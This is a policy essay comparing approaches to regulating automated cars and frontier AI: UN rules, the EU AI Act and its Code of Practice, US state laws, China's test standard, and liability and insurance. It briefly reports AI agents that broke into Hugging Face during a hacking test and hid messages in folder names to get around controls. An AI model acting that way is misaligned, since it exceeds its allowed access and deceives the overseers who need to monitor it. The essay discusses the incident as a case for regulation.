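Regulators have already written rules in advance for automated cars, although nobody can list every situation a car may encounter on the road. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, described one of its cars encountering a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in circles. He observed that no driving handbook covers that, but the car slowed down and drove safely.

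Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts with a standard, requiring ministers to write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge human drivers by much the same standard, since careless driving means falling below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

It is difficult to show in advance that a car meets this standard. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND research institute calculated how far automated cars would have to travel to demonstrate a death rate lower than that of American drivers, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need about 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover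 that distance.

Engineers therefore also search for dangerous situations. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazards, engineers improve the car or restrict where it may drive. To find unknown ones, they drive on real roads and vary conditions in simulations until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They cannot be sure how many hazards remain undiscovered, though the Good-Turing method could help them estimate how often new ones will turn up.

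For situations that engineers understand well, the United Nations has precise rules. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. If another vehicle visibly cuts in at a steady speed, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. The first part is the warning a car needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before it brakes. A car that is closing at 10 metres per second must avoid the collision if it has more than about 1.2 seconds. The formula applies to any make of vehicle and any driver, so nobody had to list them.

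UN Regulation 157 originally limited automated lane-keeping systems to 60 kilometres an hour and to roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use. Keeping the cars off city streets meant that regulators did not have to write a rule for each kind of person or animal a car might meet there. In 2022 they raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres an hour.

In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering automated driving more generally and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft relies more on management, and would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, present an organised argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it after it goes on sale.

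Driverless cars still get into situations that nobody planned for. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, which is normally sensible, and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state could do this even though nobody had listed such an accident in advance.

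Frontier models are harder to regulate than cars. A car has one job, crashes are usually obvious, and governments know how often human drivers crash. Regulators could compare a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses with a careful and competent pharmacist, but hundreds of agents working together on a break-in have no obvious human equivalent.

### From principles to detailed rules

Engineers could write the formula for cut-ins because they had studied how drivers brake. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments similarly make frontier AI regulation more specific as they learn more. Governments would begin mostly with principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, though they could turn some requirements into specific rules immediately. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers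 applied the principles, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. Governments would later turn more of the principles into detailed rules, such as a fixed procedure for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities.

Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. They think principles adapt better to new circumstances but cost more to enforce and leave developers less certain about what to do.

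The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise and that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since an inspector who could not design a test of a chatbot's answers about babies may still notice that the developer never ran one. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's. A developer that knows more than the inspector and wants to release its product may be able to hide the missing test. Without close oversight, a principle that AI should be safe would let each company decide what "safe" means. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that people who reject their assumptions might prefer more detailed rules from the start.

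### Measuring the wrong thing

Specific rules often use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger. Many governments restrict knives above a certain length, although shorter knives can also kill and most long ones are used harmlessly. For AI, lawmakers often use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

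A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the network's adjustable connections) times the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the model would be just above the threshold, but it would probably be little more dangerous.

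The proxy also gets worse with time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the compute. They can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer about each question, without using more training compute.

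Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and regulators can use it to choose which models to examine more closely. This is a sensible use of an imperfect proxy, because a harmless model above the threshold only has to go through extra tests. But a dangerous model below it would escape attention unless the regulator could also act on other evidence, such as test results or incident reports.

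### Letting firms write their own obligations

Critics of management-based regulation object that it lets companies write their own obligations. A developer could list only the dangers that are cheap to control and prove that it had controlled them all. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that a food company gains little by recording a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially if it would be expensive to fix.

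Inspections of American fish processors were too infrequent and limited to catch many problems. The Food and Drug Administration visited each firm only once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time, that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

Paperwork can hide serious dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a formal argument that the aircraft was safe. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

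A poor proxy can also mislead the company that relies on it. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, although a federal rule already required such plants to analyse and control their chemical hazards. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had given a false picture of its safety. That rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls and cuts, so it can be low even when the risk of an explosion is high.

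Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out the plan. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared factories in states that require such planning with factories in other states. She found that the planning laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%, though the effect lasted only about six years. The factories reported their own releases, so the true reduction may have been smaller. They could also save money by wasting fewer chemicals. An AI developer that finds a danger may instead have to delay a profitable release, which gives it less reason to follow a voluntary plan.

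Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that management-based strategies deserve more use but are too unreliable to be society's main protection for the environment. This is compatible with Coglianese's later enthusiasm for applying them to AI, because the most suitable kind of rule for a very varied technology may still be unreliable.

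Regulators can make evasion harder. Canada approves fish processors' plans before they take effect, while the United States checks them only afterwards. Outside auditors can add inspections, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The US Department of Agriculture combines meat processors' plans with limits on salmonella and E. coli in samples of meat. Similarly, a regulator could let a chatbot's developer write its own plan for preventing overdoses, and have pharmacists check the chatbot's answers every month. If the pharmacists kept finding dangerous answers of a kind the plan left out, the regulator could reject the plan without having a better list of its own.

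## What laws and bills require in advance

The EU, China and three American states have adopted rules for general-purpose AI models that apply before harm occurs. Most of the main duties depend on a list of kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks. A few don't, and none requires a list of everything a model might produce.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and listed others as high-risk, including hiring, lending and marking exams. A company selling a program to screen job applicants would have to manage its risks, keep records and make sure people could oversee it, while a company selling a spam filter would have almost no new duties.

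Legislators could list these uses without predicting what a screening program might write about an applicant. But they had to know what each product was for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. This problem became hard to ignore when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were still working on the text.

The final Act of 2024 therefore regulates models as well as uses. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built the models, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties depends on a list of harms. The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models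 secure, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Act does not make clear what "assess and mitigate" requires, which could mean anything from a page of written assurances to a year of experiments. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but CSET explains that regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act. Other companies must demonstrate compliance in their own way. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code, while Meta refused to sign it.

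### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers systemic risk. A developer first writes a framework for assessing and controlling these risks, then applies it to each model before release.

The developer must always assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
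- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Under the Code, a developer must also search for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, so a developer that followed it would have had reason to ask whether its chatbot encouraged delusions. The search must also take account of past incidents and near misses.

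The Code does not cover some familiar harms, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A chatbot's misstatement of a toddler's painkiller dose probably does not qualify, since much weaker models make the same mistake.

Under the Code, the developer writes scenarios of how each risk it identifies could lead to harm. One might describe a criminal with little training who uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer may judge its own scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues recommend similar scenarios but want independent underwriters to judge them.

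The developer then tests the model. Some of the tests must be open-ended and look for unexpected behaviour, so this duty does not depend on a list. Next, the developer estimates the probability and severity of each risk. This is the closest the Code comes to premise 1, the claim that a rule written in advance presupposes a list of outcomes with their probabilities. But the Code accepts words instead of numbers, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact, so developers can comply even when nobody can measure the probability. However, "unlikely" may mean one in ten to one developer and one in ten thousand to another.

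The developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers set out in its framework. For the four specified risks, the tiers must be based on measurable abilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For example, a developer might define a hacking tier as the ability to break into a well-defended company network in half of all attempts without human help, and decide beforehand what safeguards a model at that tier would need. The developer may proceed only if the risks are acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability and for the accuracy of similar past assessments.

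Developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET thinks making them choose early offers some protection, because they cannot then adjust the limit to suit a particular release. They can still set a lenient limit at the start.

The developer must normally give the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report by the time it releases the model, but it does not need the office's approval to release it. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can illustrate a test, but they provide little information about rare failures. Even if all five were harmless, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

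The developer must also forecast in its framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, such as a 30% chance of reaching the next hacking tier within a year. Many forecasts will be wrong, because trends are a poor guide to particular abilities. The Code sets no standard of accuracy, but officials could compare old forecasts with what happened and learn how far to trust new ones.

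The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. Under the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient, the executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development. Regulators can impose this duty without listing the possible harms. An executive with clear responsibility for risk, and no stake in finishing the work, might have stopped OpenAI's hacking test after the alarm in June, even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face.

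### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

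The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that officials expect providers to have worked out which rules apply to them, drafted the documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he has seen the process from their side.

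The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. These channels can bring in reports of harms that nobody had listed in advance.

Officials need expertise to use this information. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led work on the safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

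### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or require the state's permission to release a model.

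SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

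The definition lists kinds of harm but omits some, such as wrong medical advice. Even if that were included, a chatbot whose advice led to 1,000 toddlers being poisoned in separate accidents would not meet the threshold of 50 victims in one incident.

The Hugging Face break-in may not have counted as a critical safety incident either. Three of the law's four categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of these seems to have occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hid messages in folder names, but lawyers could argue about whether that deceived OpenAI and how much it raised the risk. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if no one is injured.

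An early federal draft would have narrowed these gaps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions and requirements of the three laws nearly identical, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states coordinated them. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, state that New York counts a risk as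 catastrophic only above 100 casualties, compared with 50 in the other two states. New York has since amended its law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended thresholds as close to those of Illinois, so the figure of 100 probably comes from the earlier version.

Illinois's law also takes effect in January 2027, but its main duties begin a year later, when large developers will have to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains any failures, and the developer publishes a redacted copy. The auditor could discover that a company skipped a test its framework required, without knowing what the test would have found. A company whose framework overlooked a danger could still pass. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first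 violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for companies with revenues above $500 million.

### Bills in Congress and a voluntary accord

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

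The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

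The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

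The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, or how fast the inputs used to develop them grow. Suppose the regulator limited a developer to three times the computing power it used for training the previous year. An inspector could check this without knowing what the next model would be able to do. But without knowing that, the regulator would struggle to show that three was a better limit than two or ten.

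Congress can also give an official the power to block dangerous models without listing their possible outputs. The official must still explain why a particular model is too dangerous, and will probably rely on evidence about known kinds of harm, such as results from a test of hacking ability.

The White House has negotiated a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

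### China's test questions

China's national rules for providers of public generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, describes what an assessment should cover. It is formally a recommendation, but it gives companies a benchmark for meeting their legal duty.

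The standard names 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

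Assessors also test refusals with two sets of questions. They draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They draw another 300 or more that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. A chatbot that refused every question about medicine could therefore fail, as could one that answered everything.

This is a performance rule based on a list of kinds of harm and a sample of outputs. A government can therefore set a numerical limit without listing every answer, but this limit is loose. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 11% of questions still has about a one in six chance of passing a test of 1,000. If the questions are spread evenly over the 31 risks, a model could also fail every question about three of them and still pass.

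The pass rate does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers. A provider that writes its own questions may also train the model to do well only on those. Officials can reduce this problem by asking questions that the provider has not seen.

### Which duties need a list

The table shows the status of the main duties in December 2026 and the kind of list each one needs.

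| Duty | Source | Status | List it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage the risks of particular uses | EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | Uses |
| Assess four specified risks | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Kinds of harm |
| Search for other risks | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Only five broad types of risk |
| Run open-ended tests and assign responsibility | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Neither outputs nor harms |
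| Publish and follow a framework | California, New York, Illinois | Law, but in force only in California | Kinds of harm |
| Report critical safety incidents | California, New York, Illinois | Law, but in force only in California | Kinds of harm |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Law, from January 2028 | None for the audit itself, but the framework it checks needs kinds of harm |
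| Obtain approval before release | MONITOR Act | Bill | None for the power, but probably kinds of harm for each decision |
| Limit the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Neither outputs nor harms |
| Hire outside auditors | White House accord | Voluntary | Neither outputs nor harms |
| Reach pass rates on test questions | China's standard | Recommended standard that supports a legal duty | Kinds of harm, with a sample of outputs |

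Howell could reply that a regulator who relies on a list of kinds of harm will miss any kind that is not on it. That objection would apply to California's definition of a critical safety incident. Duties that need no list avoid this problem, but a company can often meet them without making anyone safer, for example by appointing a risk officer whom everyone ignores. The EU's Code combines both kinds of duty, so an open-ended test can reveal a danger outside the four specified risks.

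### Disclosure, approval or rules for each use

John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It leaves the choice of safety practices to developers, who have most of the expertise, and gives officials ways to check developers' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended this approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus for published safety frameworks.

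Disclosure's main weakness is that it helps only if someone acts on it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. A developer can also publish an honest account of a weak safety plan. SB 53 lets the developer weaken the plan later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

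Supporters of approval before release want someone other than the developer to make the final decision. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), announcing the SAFE AI Act. Their case is strongest for irreversible mistakes, such as letting the public download a model that can help make a biological weapon, because no regulator can recall every copy.

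The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for testing before release works only if the testing agency can keep pace with every frontier model. It counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released six models a year and one team needed six weeks to examine a model, the agency would need about four teams to examine all 30. With only one team, it would take about three and a half years to examine one year's releases, and would come under pressure to approve models without a proper examination.

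Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, favours a market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real results. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he said that writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". A market could add examiners quickly, but verifiers who compete for developers' business may compete by being lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers could be faster and more independent, because there are so few labs to examine.

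A check before release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped them. The SAFE AI Act's checks before internal use might have stopped them, if the final text defines internal use to include safety tests.

The third approach is to regulate what people do with AI. Howell argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers should not have to manage risk alone. This approach suits harms that depend on context. For example, a health regulator already knows which doses are dangerous, who is likely to take them and what pharmacists do to prevent mistakes.

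Rules for each use work less well when the harm does not come from a regulated industry, as with the Hugging Face break-in. Howell allows for this in her latest argument by treating rules for uses as a necessary addition to managing the risks of the models themselves. For the chatbot, a health regulator could set a rule about doses, and the developer could have a duty to test whether the model helps with weapons.

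### Have the duties changed a release?

The clearest evidence comes from China, where officials were questioning models before companies could offer them to the public, the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024). An employee of one AI company said that its model had failed the first review for unclear reasons and passed the second after a process that took months. These reviews took place before the current standard, and much of the testing concerned political speech. The report shows that a government can delay a release by testing a sample of answers, but it does not show that the tests made anyone safer.

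In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The law gave outsiders a published commitment to compare with OpenAI's conduct, but it did not prevent the release.

SB 53 also did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened six months after the law took effect. OpenAI had a framework, a sandbox and monitoring tools, and it resumed the tests anyway. The law may still have prevented other failures, but there is no public evidence that its requirements have led anyone to find a serious hazard before it caused harm.

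Such evidence would be hard to find even if it existed. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary of them is not due until January 2027. Under the EU's Code, developers send full reports to the AI Office but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. There is no public record of the AI Office fining a provider or removing a model from the market under its new powers. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and the deadline for hiring auditors under the White House accord has not passed.

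The effect of a law is also hard to separate from what companies would have done without it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If one of them now delays a model, it may be following the law, its own earlier policy or its lawyers' advice about being sued. The AI Office is in the best position to find out, because the Code requires each developer to explain how it decided to proceed with a model. Officials could compare those explanations with the developer's earlier drafts and test results, and publish how many releases changed.

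## Relying on liability and insurance instead

There is little public evidence so far that the new AI laws have prevented harm. Someone who thinks rules written in advance cannot work might prefer to let people use AI systems, make companies compensate anyone the systems harm, and learn from what goes wrong. If a pharmacy's chatbot told a parent the wrong dose and a toddler fell ill, a court could order the pharmacy or the developer to pay. Other companies would have a reason to check their own chatbots.

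Howell proposes a similar alternative. In passages of her 2024 report that HealthExec quotes, she suggests that regulators consider setting up one or more insurance funds, perhaps international, to compensate people for unexpected harms. She also suggests that regulators teach people to manage their own exposure to AI, and sees some benefit in letting independent experts evaluate developers' models and training data. She compares the present to the early days of cars, and argues that people who refuse every journey that might end in harm will make no progress.

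A fund can pay the victims of an accident that nobody predicted. But it gives developers no reason to be careful unless the more dangerous ones pay more into it, which requires someone to estimate how dangerous each developer is. Victims also have to know that an AI system hurt them, and Howell herself doubts that people can detect an unknown harm even after it has happened.

In a post for AEI, Howell proposes that decision-makers compare the worst case of releasing a system with the worst case of withholding it, including the benefits people would miss, to judge when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. She leaves the decision to judgement rather than applying the maximin rule, which would choose the option with the less bad worst case. She complains that the EU's AI Act skips this comparison for the uses it bans, such as inferring employees' emotions at work.

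### Four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that help determine whether liability or regulation controls a danger better.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the danger. A company often understands its product better than officials do, and knows what it would cost to make it safer. If the company has to pay for the harm it causes, it can use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. Regulation is more attractive when officials know more, for example because they receive accident reports from a whole industry.

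The other factors are whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much liability and regulation each cost to run. Courts have to act only after an accident, while inspectors must also visit companies that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell thought these factors broadly justified existing law, which leaves ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and places more regulation on activities that threaten public health or the environment.

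Some features of frontier AI favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Some harms can also be traced: if a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose, the parent can save the answer as evidence. But if criminals use a model to write software for a cyberattack, the victims may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. The cost of inspection is also a weaker objection to regulation than usual, because there are so few frontier developers.

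### A harm too large to pay for

Suppose a developer has $2 billion to lose and its model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Spending $30 million on better monitoring would cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm to the public from $100 million to $20 million. That $80 million reduction is far more than the monitoring would cost.

The developer, however, cannot lose more than its $2 billion. Spending the $30 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $16 million, from $20 million to $4 million, so it would do better to keep the money and take the chance. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay all the damages that a court might award.

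| Developer's position | Its expected saving from the monitoring | Does the $30 million pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion to lose, always sued | $16 million | No |
| $3.75 billion to lose, always sued | $30 million | It breaks even |
| $10 billion to lose, always sued | $80 million | Yes |
| $10 billion to lose, sued one time in four | $20 million | No |

A court could try to correct for the missing lawsuits by raising damages. If victims sue only one time in four, it could award four times the harm. Here that would be $40 billion, which the developer could not pay. Trout (2024) also doubts that punitive damages make companies much more careful about accidents that hurt many people at once. A company may decide that spending on good lawyers is a safer investment than spending on accident prevention.

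A regulator could instead require every developer, rich or poor, to buy the $30 million of monitoring, but it might overestimate how well the monitoring works. If the monitoring only cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9%, the public would save $10 million at a cost of $30 million. Under liability alone, a developer that knew this and had enough money to pay for the harm would rightly refuse to buy the monitoring.

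*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) uses a mathematical model to find that either liability or regulation could be better, and that society generally benefits from using both. For example, a regulator could require the precautions it understands, and the threat of lawsuits could encourage developers to take others that only they know about.

### Can courts manage without foresight?

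If liability replaced rules written in advance, courts and companies would still have to deal with dangers nobody had thought of. Negligence covers only foreseeable kinds of harm, so the victim of an unforeseeable kind cannot recover damages for it. But a court has an easier task than a regulator, because the harm has already happened and the judge needs to consider only that kind of harm instead of listing every possible kind.

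Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives, for example. The state does not have to estimate the expected harm beforehand, as it would to set a tax on dangerous products. Partly for this reason, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) favors using liability as fully as possible and adding a tax only to make up for victims who never sue.

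Strict liability leaves developers to foresee the dangers of their own products. A developer will not guard against a danger it has never imagined, however much it would have to pay for the harm. But it has a reason to look for dangers, because it must pay even for unforeseeable harms. It may also release fewer products. If unforeseen failures have cost a developer $5 million per product on average, it should hesitate to release a new product that would earn only $3 million.

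Strict liability often has an exception for dangers that no one could have foreseen. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which legislators revised in 2024 to cover software, victims of a defective product do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the manufacturer can generally avoid paying if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A victim of a truly new danger from AI might therefore lose under this law as well.

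Negligence rules may be better at making people aware of a danger. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2024) models companies and victims who are at first unaware of some possibilities and discover them later. Examples in the 2019 draft include a new technology, a new disease, and the discovery that a familiar product can cause injury.

They assume that people who learn of a new possibility make room for it by scaling down their old probabilities in proportion. Suppose a pharmacist believes that two thirds of chatbot injuries are overdoses and one third are allergic reactions. If she learns that a tenth are something else, she revises the figures to 60% and 30%. She can use this rule to adjust the old figures, but she has to get the figure for the new possibility from somewhere else.

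Chakravarty and colleagues argue that when a court in a negligence case decides what care a danger calls for, it can help other companies learn something about how likely the danger is. Under strict liability, a court can order payment without deciding what anyone should have done. The advantage of negligence depends on judges estimating the danger well and on cases reaching judgment, since no court sets a standard of care if the parties settle privately.

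Victims may struggle to prove their case under either rule. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model anyone can download. If the chatbot gives false advice, a patient can probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also liable. To make suing easier, some reformers would have courts presume that an AI system was defective unless the company shows otherwise.

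Tran considers prevention insufficient because nobody can fully know AI's risks or their probabilities, and suggests supplementing it with strict liability and shared compensation funds. However, many harms would cross borders, and Tran doubts that governments competing to lead in AI will readily agree on a common system.

Wider liability also raises prices. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* points out that many accident victims already have health insurance. If a chatbot's developer must also insure against a poisoned toddler's hospital bill, its customers pay higher prices to fund a second policy that covers the same bill.

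Other schemes would remove lawsuits altogether. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes offering companies immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. A company that could not be sued might be more open about its mistakes, but it would also have less reason to avoid them. The scheme would therefore depend on the audits, which are themselves a requirement that applies before harm occurs.

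### When insurance makes companies careful

A developer with $2 billion to lose would not willingly insure itself against the whole $10 billion harm, because the premium without the monitoring would be at least $100 million and the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million. If the law required it to buy full cover, the monitoring would reduce its premium from $100 million to $20 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The developer would then spend $30 million on the monitoring to save $80 million.

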